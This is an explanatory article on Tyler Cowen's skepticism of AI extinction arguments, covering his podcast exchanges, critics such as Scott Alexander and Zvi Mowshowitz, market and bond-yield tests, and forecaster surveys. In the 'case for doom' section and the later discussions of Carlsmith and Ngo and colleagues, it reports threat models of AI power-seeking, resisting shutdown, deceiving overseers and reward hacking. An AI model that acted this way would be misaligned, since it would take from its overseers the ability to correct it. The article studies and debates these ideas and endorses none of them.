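# Tyler Cowen's skepticism of AI doom arguments on Conversations with Tyler and Marginal Revolution

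## Cowen, his podcast and the argument he doubts

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University. He hosts Conversations with Tyler, an interview podcast that the university's Mercatus Center produces, and writes the blog Marginal Revolution, which he founded in 2003 with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Artificial intelligence has become one of his main subjects. He expects it to change science, work and government a great deal, but he rejects the claim that it is likely to wipe out humanity and opposes a halt to its development. He has long argued with people who agree that AI is becoming very capable but disagree with him about the danger.

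Most of Cowen's guests have nothing to do with AI. Conversations with Tyler had reached its 297th episode by early December 2026, and its guests include historians, novelists, conductors and chess players. But Cowen also interviews people who build the leading AI systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has appeared twice, and Cowen interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, at that company's office. So his opinions on AI risk reach the industry directly, as well as the economists and policy people who read the blog.

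### The case for doom

AI doom is the claim that advanced AI is fairly likely to cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The proponent Cowen most often answers is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a more academic version, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

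1. AI systems come to surpass people at whatever matters for getting one's way in the world, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Human ability is not a natural ceiling, and an AI that is good at AI research can help build its successor.
2. The goals of such a system are not reliably ours. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good scores and then come apart in new circumstances. Greater intelligence does not fix this, since a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any aim.
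3. Gaining power serves almost any goal. Whatever a system is after, it will get more of it if it keeps running, if nobody edits its goals, and if it has more money, computers and influence. It needs no malice toward people, who may simply be in the way.
4. Humans cannot correct the error afterwards. A system that foresees being shut down or retrained has a reason to behave well until people are no longer able to do either. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but in this case the first serious failure could also be the last.

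Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. According to this argument, it has to succeed before anyone releases a sufficiently powerful system. The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold, and people who take the reasoning seriously differ widely over how likely that is. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds such a system with present methods, while many researchers would give it much lower odds and still call the risk unacceptable.

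### What Cowen accepts

Cowen concedes more about AI's capabilities than most skeptics do. Conversations with Tyler (2025) ended the year with a retrospective, episode 266, in which the producer, Jeff Holmes, asked Cowen listeners' questions. Cowen said his biggest AI surprise of the year was o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before answering. When it came out, he had called it AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as human experts across most mental work). He said the label was perhaps tongue-in-cheek, but he also meant it. Although o3 could not do every job, he thought it largely qualified by the old standard of matching human experts.

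Cowen accepts only part of the first step here. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than human experts, and someone can think o3 met the older definition of AGI without expecting such systems soon.

Cowen expects the change to be painful for some people, himself included. When a group of prominent mathematicians, including Terence Tao, published a statement of concern about AI in their field, Cowen (2026) wrote in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that he found a similar future for economics disturbing, because so much of his own status rests on particular modes of economic thought. He still expected enormous benefits to the science. He disputed one part of the statement, the claim that the people who control AI will largely decide whether it helps or harms mathematics, because he saw no argument for it. He has also funded alignment work through his grant program, Emergent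 Ventures, though he says he was never convinced that AI will destroy the world.

Cowen's forecast for AI's effect on economic growth is modest. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), he assumed that the American economy grows by an average of 2.2 percent a year and guessed that AI would add half a percentage point, with total growth of 5 percent as his upper bound. Clark expected between 3 and 5 percent. Cowen said he heard figures of 20 and 30 percent all the time and called them absurd. After ten years, an extra half point of annual growth would leave the economy about 5 percent bigger than it would be without AI, while growth of 20 percent a year would make it about six times its present size.

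Cowen thinks AGI has already arrived, but he keeps his forecast modest because he thinks people and institutions set the pace. Suppose clinical trials and approvals take up half the time needed to develop a drug, and AI does the rest of the work instantly. The drug arrives in half the time, and a more intelligent AI would not make it arrive any sooner. Cowen's own examples come mostly from government. He told Clark that parts of the federal bureaucracy still run software from the 1960s, and that if officials decided AI could replace half the staff of the Department of Education, he did not understand who would carry out the switch. He also asked how likely legislators were to protect half of today's jobs with rules like those that shield lawyers and doctors. He suggested that this might be the best available outcome, since people would put up with the technology if they still had somewhere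 to go in the morning.

He has held to this view, with a small shift. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), he recalled that the computer boom of 1995 to 1998 had raised productivity growth by at least half a point, and said he would be shocked if AI did not do as much. His best guess from March 2025 now sounded more like a minimum, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one was for growth and the later one for productivity. He also rejected "the crazy utopian or dystopian estimates."

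Slow growth is weaker evidence against doom than it first appears, because a system inside a laboratory could become dangerous years before hospitals and ministries learn to use it, with no visible effect on national income. The bottlenecks behind slow growth are still relevant. If turning intelligence into physical results is slow and depends on other people's cooperation, then an AI trying to gain power faces the same obstacles as an AI trying to speed up drug approvals. Yudkowsky's side would answer that a far more intelligent system would not wait for permission and would find ways around the people who slow it down. The two sides disagree about how much intelligence alone can accomplish against human inertia, and growth forecasts do not settle that question.

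### The answer of December 2025

The retrospective episode also contains the most concise statement of Cowen's position. A listener, David Golden, asked what would make dialogue about AI risk more productive, and said it was depressing to watch Cowen and people like Zvi Mowshowitz talk past each other. Mowshowitz writes a very long newsletter on AI developments and thinks the danger is grave.

Cowen replied that it should be depressing. He said people more worried than he was should build up a literature through peer review, in which independent specialists scrutinize a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. As far as he could tell, they had refused to do this for years. He added that market prices did not reflect what they claimed was coming, and that even superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments, mostly disagreed with them.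 He concluded that the "burden of proof is on them."

Holmes objected mildly, asking why Cowen insisted on the slow academic route when the subject moves fast and most of the discussion happens in online essays. Cowen replied that people worried about AI should do both, and that they had already written the essays. He cited climate science as a field that refereeing had improved. He also told Conversations with Tyler listeners that he had volunteered to referee papers on AI risk for free and was still waiting to be asked.

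In this answer, Cowen pointed to three groups who might be expected to notice a sound argument for catastrophe (referees, investors and practiced forecasters) and observed that the worriers had won over none of them. He did not address the four steps. He did not say that AI will stay below human ability, that training will instill the right goals, or that people will be able to switch off a system that goes wrong. Relying on such groups is a reasonable way to judge a claim one cannot check directly, and it fits his view, set out in a 2023 essay, that nobody can foresee the longer-run results of AI. But his approach also depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. If the evidence is thin on every side, whoever carries the burden loses, and Cowen has assigned it to the people who want to slow down. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky would assign it to the companies building the systems.

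### With guests

Cowen mostly asks questions on his podcast, and when he gives a view on AI risk there, he tends to do so in a sentence or two.

He comes closest to a debate in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025). Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, named Mowshowitz as his guide to AI news and called him levelheaded. Cowen found that a funny word for someone who "thinks it's going to kill us all." Silver thought the AI safety community underrated political constraints and human adaptability, and he doubted that rough AGI would lead easily to superintelligence. Yet he had recently written that his P(doom), his personal probability of catastrophe, had gone up. He had also just predicted that AI would need at least another decade to match the best human forecasters, so Cowen teased him for thinking that a machine could not be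 a superforecaster but could "do us all in."

Silver worried that people would use AI to kill other people, through easier weapons, terrorism or dangerous chemicals. Cowen answered that these would be bad events but not doom, and that drones already cause bad events every day. The distinction is fair, since a terrorist attack that kills thousands is not extinction. Silver's next point was harder to dismiss. He said some future technology might favor attack so heavily that any one crazy person with access could destroy the world. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and it requires no AI with goals of its own. Cowen did not respond to this point. He turned to the psychology of the worriers, asking whether they like the idea of holding secret knowledge and why belief in doom goes along with polyamory, as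 he thinks it does. He suspected a predisposition toward both. Even if he is right, that explains who finds the argument attractive but doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

Altman brought up AI takeover himself, near the end of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said people usually worry about bad actors using AI or a misaligned AI seizing control on purpose. He found it scarier that the whole world might talk to one model, which could gradually convince everyone of something without intending to. Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and that he worries about this less than many of his friends in AI do. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. This is a real objection to one of the routes by which an AI might gain influence, though a lecturer's experience may be a poor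 guide to a system that talks privately with a large share of humanity every day. Altman then described a future moment when a superintelligence is safety-tested, ready to launch and still under human supervision, and wondered what one should type into it. Yudkowsky would deny that such a moment is likely to come, but Cowen asked only whether Altman had a tentative answer.

Cowen discusses competition among AI companies with several guests, and sees both benefits and risks in it. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, fears that large AI models will concentrate power. Cowen told him that free, openly available models trail the best proprietary ones by perhaps nine months, so the market is extraordinarily competitive and the gains will go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu gave that scenario a probability of about 30 percent, and Cowen asked why it was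 not 95. With Clark, though, Cowen had presented the same competition as a worry. His former colleague Vernon Smith once argued that a sector with about six rivals behaves much like a perfectly competitive one, and Cowen asked what room that would leave any AI company to act more ethically than it must to stay in business. Clark hoped that business customers would demand safety from AI companies, much as the operators of car fleets ask about seat belts and accident rates. Cowen doubted that more information would change behavior much, and described himself as inclined to be an accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go faster because they believe the benefits will outweigh the harms.

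In the conversation with Clark, Cowen described a loss of human control that he rather likes, though extinction did not come up. He imagined the government of Peru handing its schools, then its pensions, then its defense to AI systems, probably American ones, until little of the state was Peruvian except the flags and the accents. He said that if the systems simply did the right thing, that world seemed to him better than the present one, though he was not sure people wanted it. Believers in the doom argument could agree with that conditional claim. They disagree with Cowen about whether anyone knows how to build systems that would keep doing the right thing once the Peruvians could no longer take the power back.

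## Whether anyone can forecast the outcome

Cowen (2023) explained why he distrusts predictions about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He claims that nobody knows enough about the long run to make the doom argument, and he does not try to refute the argument itself.

### The argument for radical agnosticism

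Cowen argues that Americans, unless they are very old or served in Korea or Vietnam, have lived their whole lives without truly radical technological change, in a country that dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe. He thinks AI is ending that technological stability, and that events in Ukraine or Taiwan may end American dominance and safety. In his view, people who have never experienced such upheaval do not know how to respond to it, so he sees most reactions to AI, including the optimistic ones, as ways of coping.

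Cowen argues that no one who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of what they would bring. Printing helped produce the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also led to the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks people had just as little idea at the start of the fossil fuel era, and when they first used fire. He concludes that people can predict the short-run effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one, including Yudkowsky and Altman, can predict its medium-term or long-term effects. He therefore favors radical agnosticism about AI. Because no one can foresee its longer-run results, he considers every specific scenario unlikely, and extinction is one distant possibility among many equally distant ones.

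He also thinks that arguing about doom distorts people's judgment. Destruction, he argues, is easier than creation and much easier to describe. Saying "Boom!" is enough, whereas nobody can explain in advance how millions of people will adapt to a new technology and keep a society running. People who try to reason out the future from a blank slate therefore grow gloomier the longer they continue. Cowen instead recommends the outlook of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed that social order arises without anyone planning it, or perhaps of Karl Popper, the philosopher who rejected historical prophecy.

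Mowshowitz, who answered the essay line by line, said this did not describe him and that he almost never hears worriers reason that way. He thinks the world suits human beings because human intelligence has been shaping it without opposition from a rival intelligence, and that AI could change that. Cowen's warning still applies to anyone who finds a story convincing because it is vivid. But readers can't use it to work out how much to lower an estimate, or to show that an argument is wrong.

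### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with people worried about AI, called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine." Alexander gives the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that they couldn't predict what the ship would do.

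Cowen expects a great deal of disruption from AI, but he says the risk of extinction should not impress anyone much, so he needs some reason to treat that risk as small. Alexander looked for one and considered base rates first. Perhaps there have been a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed everybody. Alexander answered that one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, after which the earlier one disappeared. Nobody knows that each new species wiped out its predecessor, but Alexander uses the example only to show that the estimated risk depends on which list AI belongs to. Cowen had given no argument for putting it on the list of inventions.

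Even the friendlier list implies a non-negligible risk. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After a hundred safe inventions, it puts the chance that the next one is fatal at 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. Few people would board a plane with those odds. Cowen anticipated the comparison with a plane that may not land safely and replied that staying on the ground is not an option. His reply is an argument about what to do and does not change the size of the risk.

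Alexander's second candidate was the claim that every specific scenario is unlikely. If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance might seem to be 1 percent, but the number of futures depends on how finely someone describes them. The starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and thinking up more harmless reasons for the visit doesn't make the ship safer.

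In reply, Mowshowitz asked what counts as a specific scenario, because he thinks a very large number of different futures end with AI in charge. An AI might improve itself quickly or slowly. It might seize power by deception, or people might hand power over because it is convenient. Mowshowitz said his worry does not depend on any one of these scenarios. He argued that things that are much more intelligent and faster than people, and that can copy themselves, will by default end up in charge. He compared this to a broad prediction about fire that someone could have made correctly without any details: humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need.

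Mowshowitz is correct on the logic, because the doom argument could succeed even if Cowen's premise is true. If a hundred scenarios each have a 1 percent chance, and forty of them end with humans losing control, then the chance of losing control is 40 percent even though each scenario is unlikely.

But the premise does not show that the number is forty rather than two. Mowshowitz suggested that a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and notice that most contain little that humans value. This repeats the mistake Alexander found in Cowen, because it treats every possibility as equally likely. Companies train systems on human writing and keep the ones that behave as they want, so the minds they produce are not a random sample. That process may fail for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, but how often it fails depends on the training, so it can't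 be worked out by counting possible minds.

Alexander said a real agnostic should start from 50 percent for any statement about which they are totally uncertain, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic." That works for a single meaningless statement, but it gives contradictory results for AI. "AI will kill everyone," "AI will leave people in charge and much richer" and "AI will change little" cannot each have a probability of 50 percent, because no two of them can be true together. Dividing the future into these three outcomes gives each a third, dividing it into a hundred gives each 1 percent, and a true agnostic has no reason to prefer either division. Agnosticism therefore justifies neither near-certainty of doom nor confidence in safety. Alexander's own figure was 33 percent, which he said came from thinking about the question at length. Cowen never gave a number, and Alexander complained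 that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1 to 33 percent.

### The challenge to short the market

Cowen also has a test for people who say they can see further than he can. If they expect disaster, he thinks they should be shorting the market, which means making a trade that profits if share prices fall. In an earlier blog post he listed ten standard answers he hears when he asks why they aren't, and called them "first-order wrong", meaning that they dismiss the question without much thought. Some people ask why they should have to gamble, and Cowen replies that the trade would be a hedge for someone with their beliefs. Others say that they don't know when the world will end, that they could not collect if it ended suddenly, that they would have no use for the money, or that they have already done well out of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He left readers to work out most of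 the errors themselves, with help from an AI model if necessary.

He renewed the challenge in August 2026. The science writer Tom Chivers had said shorting the market would be either terrible or pointless, because his median expectation was an enormous boom, with a small but real chance that AI kills everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replied that worriers could keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "seriously out of the money puts." A put is an option to sell at a fixed price, and an out-of-the-money put is cheap because it pays only if the market falls a long way. Since few worriers buy them, Cowen suspects they don't, deep down, expect things to be so bad.

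An invented example shows why the difference between the two trades matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI makes shares double and a 30 percent chance of doom, made up of a 20 percent chance of sudden extinction and a 10 percent chance that shares halve in a panic before extinction. This person can short $100 of shares, or pay $1 for a put that lets them sell those shares for $70.

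| Outcome (illustration only) | Chance | $100 short | $1 put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares double | 70% | −$100 | −$1 |
| Sudden extinction | 20% | $0 | −$1 |
| Panic first, shares halve | 10% | +$50 | +$19 |
| Expected result | | −$65 | +$1 |

The short loses $65 on average, even though the investor thinks doom is quite likely. So declining to short the market is almost no evidence of whether someone believes in doom. The put makes a small profit on average, which supports Cowen's narrower advice. It may be worth buying even at a somewhat higher price, because money is especially useful in a panic. People buy fire insurance for the same reason.

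The put is worth much less to an investor who is unsure when the panic will come. If the 10 percent chance of a panic is spread over ten years, a one-year put has roughly a 1 percent chance of paying $20, so it is worth about 20 cents. Cowen is right that nobody needs a ten-year option, but someone who buys a new put every year pays a new premium each time. Whether that is sensible depends on what the market charges, and Cowen gave no prices.

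The puts also pay only if markets panic before the catastrophe, so they would be worthless if extinction came without warning. Cowen took up this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). He found it odd for people to claim that they can see the danger coming but that nobody else will notice as the evidence piles up. He also pointed out that someone who bought puts out of savings and then died suddenly would have given up no consumption. When Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who often covers AI risk, objected that it is hard to know which shares to short, Cowen answered that the danger then cannot be very systemic.

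The first of these points has some force, because cyberattacks and other accidents would presumably alarm investors long before an AI could take over. But proponents of the doom argument expect little warning, because a system trying to avoid correction will behave well until correction is impossible. A person can accept that reasoning today without expecting later events to convince everyone else in time. Cowen called this position absurd, though he granted that it is not strictly self-contradictory.

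Another reply is that the worriers are already betting on what they believe. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that people worried about AI have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this might kill everyone, and the first belief matters much more to an investor than the second. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it slightly embarrassing that worriers and optimists are so hard to tell apart by their investment advice.

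Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposted a simple portfolio model that points to the same conclusion. In the model, believing that doom is more likely leads people to spend more now but does not change the share of their savings that they should hold in stocks. This result assumes that the average return and riskiness of stocks stay constant over time, which excludes the crash that Cowen has in mind.

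Some of the worriers also bet on more than rising share prices. Noah Kreutter, a trader who took part in the forum discussion *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, favored combining AI shares with bets on large price swings and on rising interest rates. The bet on rates follows from an economic argument that gives a better test of market opinion than share prices do.

### What interest rates show

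Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either a boom or extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. Lenders would then be scarce and borrowers would have to pay more. In the simplest version,

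real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (risk aversion × growth rate)

Share prices are a poorer guide because a boom raises profits, but the chance of extinction lowers the value of owning anything. Even a boom has an uncertain effect on share prices, since higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

Under the formula, the rise in interest rates depends heavily on what people believe about AI. Chow and colleagues define a successful transformation as world economic growth above 30 percent a year. With risk aversion set at 1, growth of 30 percent instead of 2 percent would raise rates by 28 percentage points. A 90 percent chance of extinction within 20 years would add about 12 points, and a 30 percent chance spread over 30 years would add 1.2.

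In May 2026 one standard measure of the long-run real interest rate was about 2 percent after inflation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. If the formula is right, investors expect neither explosive growth nor anything like Yudkowsky's odds of doom. A moderate risk of doom is much harder to rule out, because ordinary events can hide a change of about a percentage point in the rate. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) linked jumps in real yields to tariffs and to the start of the war between the United States and Iran. A Reuters columnist thought long-term rates might be rising because AI companies are borrowing and spending so much, which would not be evidence for or against extinction.

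In an earlier forum version of their argument, Chow and colleagues left open whether low interest rates meant that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who recognized the error could profit. Mowshowitz thought that markets were wrong, that hardly anyone in the bond market believed in transformative AI, and that the few who did had better trades available.

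Some economists doubt the formula itself. In a passage posted on Marginal Revolution as *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker noted that AI might make goods much better as well as more plentiful. A dollar might then buy more happiness in the future than it does today, so people would save more. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he advises caution about inferring beliefs about AI from bond yields.

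In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. They cannot tell which extreme, because today's savings would be worthless both in a world without people and in a world without scarcity, so both prospects affect bond prices in the same way. A 2025 Marginal Revolution post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, quoted the study and answered the question in its title with "No." The updated paper, also titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), gives that answer less support. It covered 30 releases and found that the falls were concentrated around those that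 forecasters took as good news about the pace of progress. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors may take the possibility of a transformation seriously.

A decline in yields could even be good news. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors may expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, which would make its debt more attractive. Bond prices are evidence against predictions of extreme and imminent change, but they cannot show that the probability of doom is low, as Cowen's position requires.

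### What the superforecasters predicted

Cowen also cites superforecasters. The main evidence about their views comes from a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 percent and 12 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. Cowen is therefore right that superforecasters mostly disagree with people who worry about AI doom.

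By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute checked the forecasts against them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

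This weakens the superforecasters' authority on AI, but it doesn't prove the specialists right about extinction, because predicting a mathematics score is a different task from predicting whether people will keep control of the AI they build. The institute also found that participants who did better on the short-term questions were systematically neither more nor less worried about the long run.

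In another project, reported in 2024, the institute gathered 22 people who disagreed sharply and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much. That is some evidence against Cowen's idea that arguing at length makes people pessimistic, since the skeptics did so and stayed skeptical. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Over that period, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity very severe harm, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

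### Denying foresight while citing forecasters

Cowen's essay holds that no one can predict the longer-run results of a radical technology. If so, traders and superforecasters can't predict them either. If nobody in 1450 could have foreseen the Reformation, investors couldn't have, and calm market prices would have reflected only their ignorance.

Cowen's two positions are consistent if he treats prices and tournaments as a test of the worriers rather than as forecasts. People who know something others don't can usually profit from it or persuade a skeptical expert, and he thinks the worriers have done neither. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone like Alexander, who claimed only that the risk was large enough to matter. To call the risk small, Cowen would have to trust market prices as a guide to the long run, and he gives no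 reason in his essay to do so.

Cowen also makes forecasts. In a 2026 speech reported by Fortune (2026), he said that "AI will not bring mass unemployment." Asked that year what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance, he answered, "Not much." He might defend these as short-term predictions, which he allows in his essay. But he also predicted in the essay that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, and he can't defend that as a short-term prediction. He bases it mainly on history, arguing that printing and fire turned out well on balance, so AI probably will too. This base-rate argument is only as good as the comparison between AI and a printing press, which has no aims of its own that people might need to stop it from pursuing.

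## Whether the worriers owe a formal, peer-reviewed model

Cowen bases his optimism on a loose comparison with printing and fire, but he asks for a much more rigorous argument from people who worry about AI doom. Since 2023 he has wanted them to write their case as a formal model, with explicit assumptions and equations or probabilities that others can check, and to get it through peer review.

### What Cowen has asked for

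In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading attempt at a canonical paper on AGI risk. He specified a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or a calibration (numbers fitted to data) showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 answered that no single paper was canonical, and offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's book. Cowen had also asked people who ought to know, and one replied "zero." He urged worriers to try *Nature* or *Science*, then a lesser journal, and to post the paper and the referee reports online so that everyone could judge them. He granted that the lack of such a paper did not make the claims wrong.

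The same month, Cowen described what a model might contain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and put the chance of doom above 80 percent, had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may favor AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Cowen asked for two additions in his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). The first was that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while AIs will evolve to please. The second came from the economics of contracts. An employer who cannot watch a worker all day can tie pay to results. A worker who doesn't mind risk will then put in the ideal amount of effort, and one who dislikes risk will slack somewhat but still do a fair amount. Cowen thought people could manage AIs the same way and stop investing in any that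 shirked altogether.

He acknowledged that both assumptions hold only for a time, and the disagreement is about what happens afterwards. People select AIs by the behavior they can see, and a contract works only while the employer can withhold something. The doom argument concerns systems that behave well until people lose that leverage. A model could at least show what determines when they lose it.

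In May 2023 Cowen made his request on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast. The post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him asking for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end." He said that COVID and climate change both have many models, which people test against data, but that twenty years of discussion about AGI had not produced one.

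A commenter on that post then built a toy model in which alignment rises at first, then falls rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. The commenter called it too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That was a reasonable verdict, but it means a mathematical model alone would not be enough for him. He also wants some empirical support, which is much harder to supply.

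### The case for asking

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 1 percent can fairly say that the whole subject is murky, but someone who puts it at 80 or 99 percent is claiming to understand a mechanism. Cowen thinks the second person should be able to lay out the mechanism's parts and show how they fit together. He also noticed that Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz often cite published models on almost every other subject. He asked why, if the future of the world is at stake, they wouldn't try every format that might convince people, including the one scientists trust most.

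He defended peer review more fully in Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025). He said its main benefit is that a literature shows which questions are critical. In climate science, for example, he thinks the claim that the planet is warming held up under scrutiny from many directions, while the claim that the costs of warming are rising turned out to be much weaker. He cited his colleague Bryan Caplan's advice to trust literatures, not individual papers. He has also told philanthropists that such a project would be cheap to fund.

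Climate scientists had a great advantage because they could measure temperatures and already knew the physics of carbon dioxide, while nobody has a record of past losses of control to AI. But estimates of what warming will cost also go well beyond the historical record, and Cowen thinks peer review was most useful in sorting through them. Referees might sort claims about AI in the same way, perhaps finding good support for the claim that AI will surpass people and much less for the claim that nobody could correct it afterwards.

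Cowen suspects that some key figures avoid review because they are insecure about their arguments, but he offered this as a guess, and it is hard to test. According to the EconTalk summary he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. This is his better reason for placing the burden on them, since people who want to restrict others usually owe them an explanation.

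### Carlsmith's six premises

When Cowen asked for a paper, people offered him three, including a long report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
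|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that would not seek power is much harder than building one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
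| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without changing the original figures for the premises. Raising just two premises, the first to 90 percent and the third to 60 percent, doubles the result to about 11 percent. Someone who agrees with Cowen that AGI has already arrived might set the first premise close to 100 percent, which alone gives about 8 percent.

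Carlsmith's model is formal in the sense that a critic can see and replace each assumption, but it is not calibrated, because the inputs are his own judgments, as he says repeatedly. With low and high inputs, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

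The structure of Carlsmith's argument is also open to dispute. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that asking what must go wrong, instead of what must go right, may push estimates down. Suppose three independent failures each have a 20 percent chance. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8 percent if catastrophe requires all three, but 49 percent if safety requires avoiding every one. Good referees would ask Carlsmith which description fits. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) partly provides the literature Cowen wants. It restates the premises as separate claims, such as those about misalignment and power-seeking, and reviews the evidence for each.

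### What referees have accepted

Another paper people offered Cowen, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022), did pass peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2024. Ngo and colleagues connect the doom argument to the way companies train AI. They argue that a very capable system trained with current methods may learn to "reward hack," or get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and may do so knowing how its developers test it. It may then form goals that differ from theirs and seek power to pursue them, while giving few outward signs. But Ngo and colleagues attach no probability to any of this, and they admit that many of their concepts "remain abstract and informal," so Cowen can fairly say that the paper is not a model.

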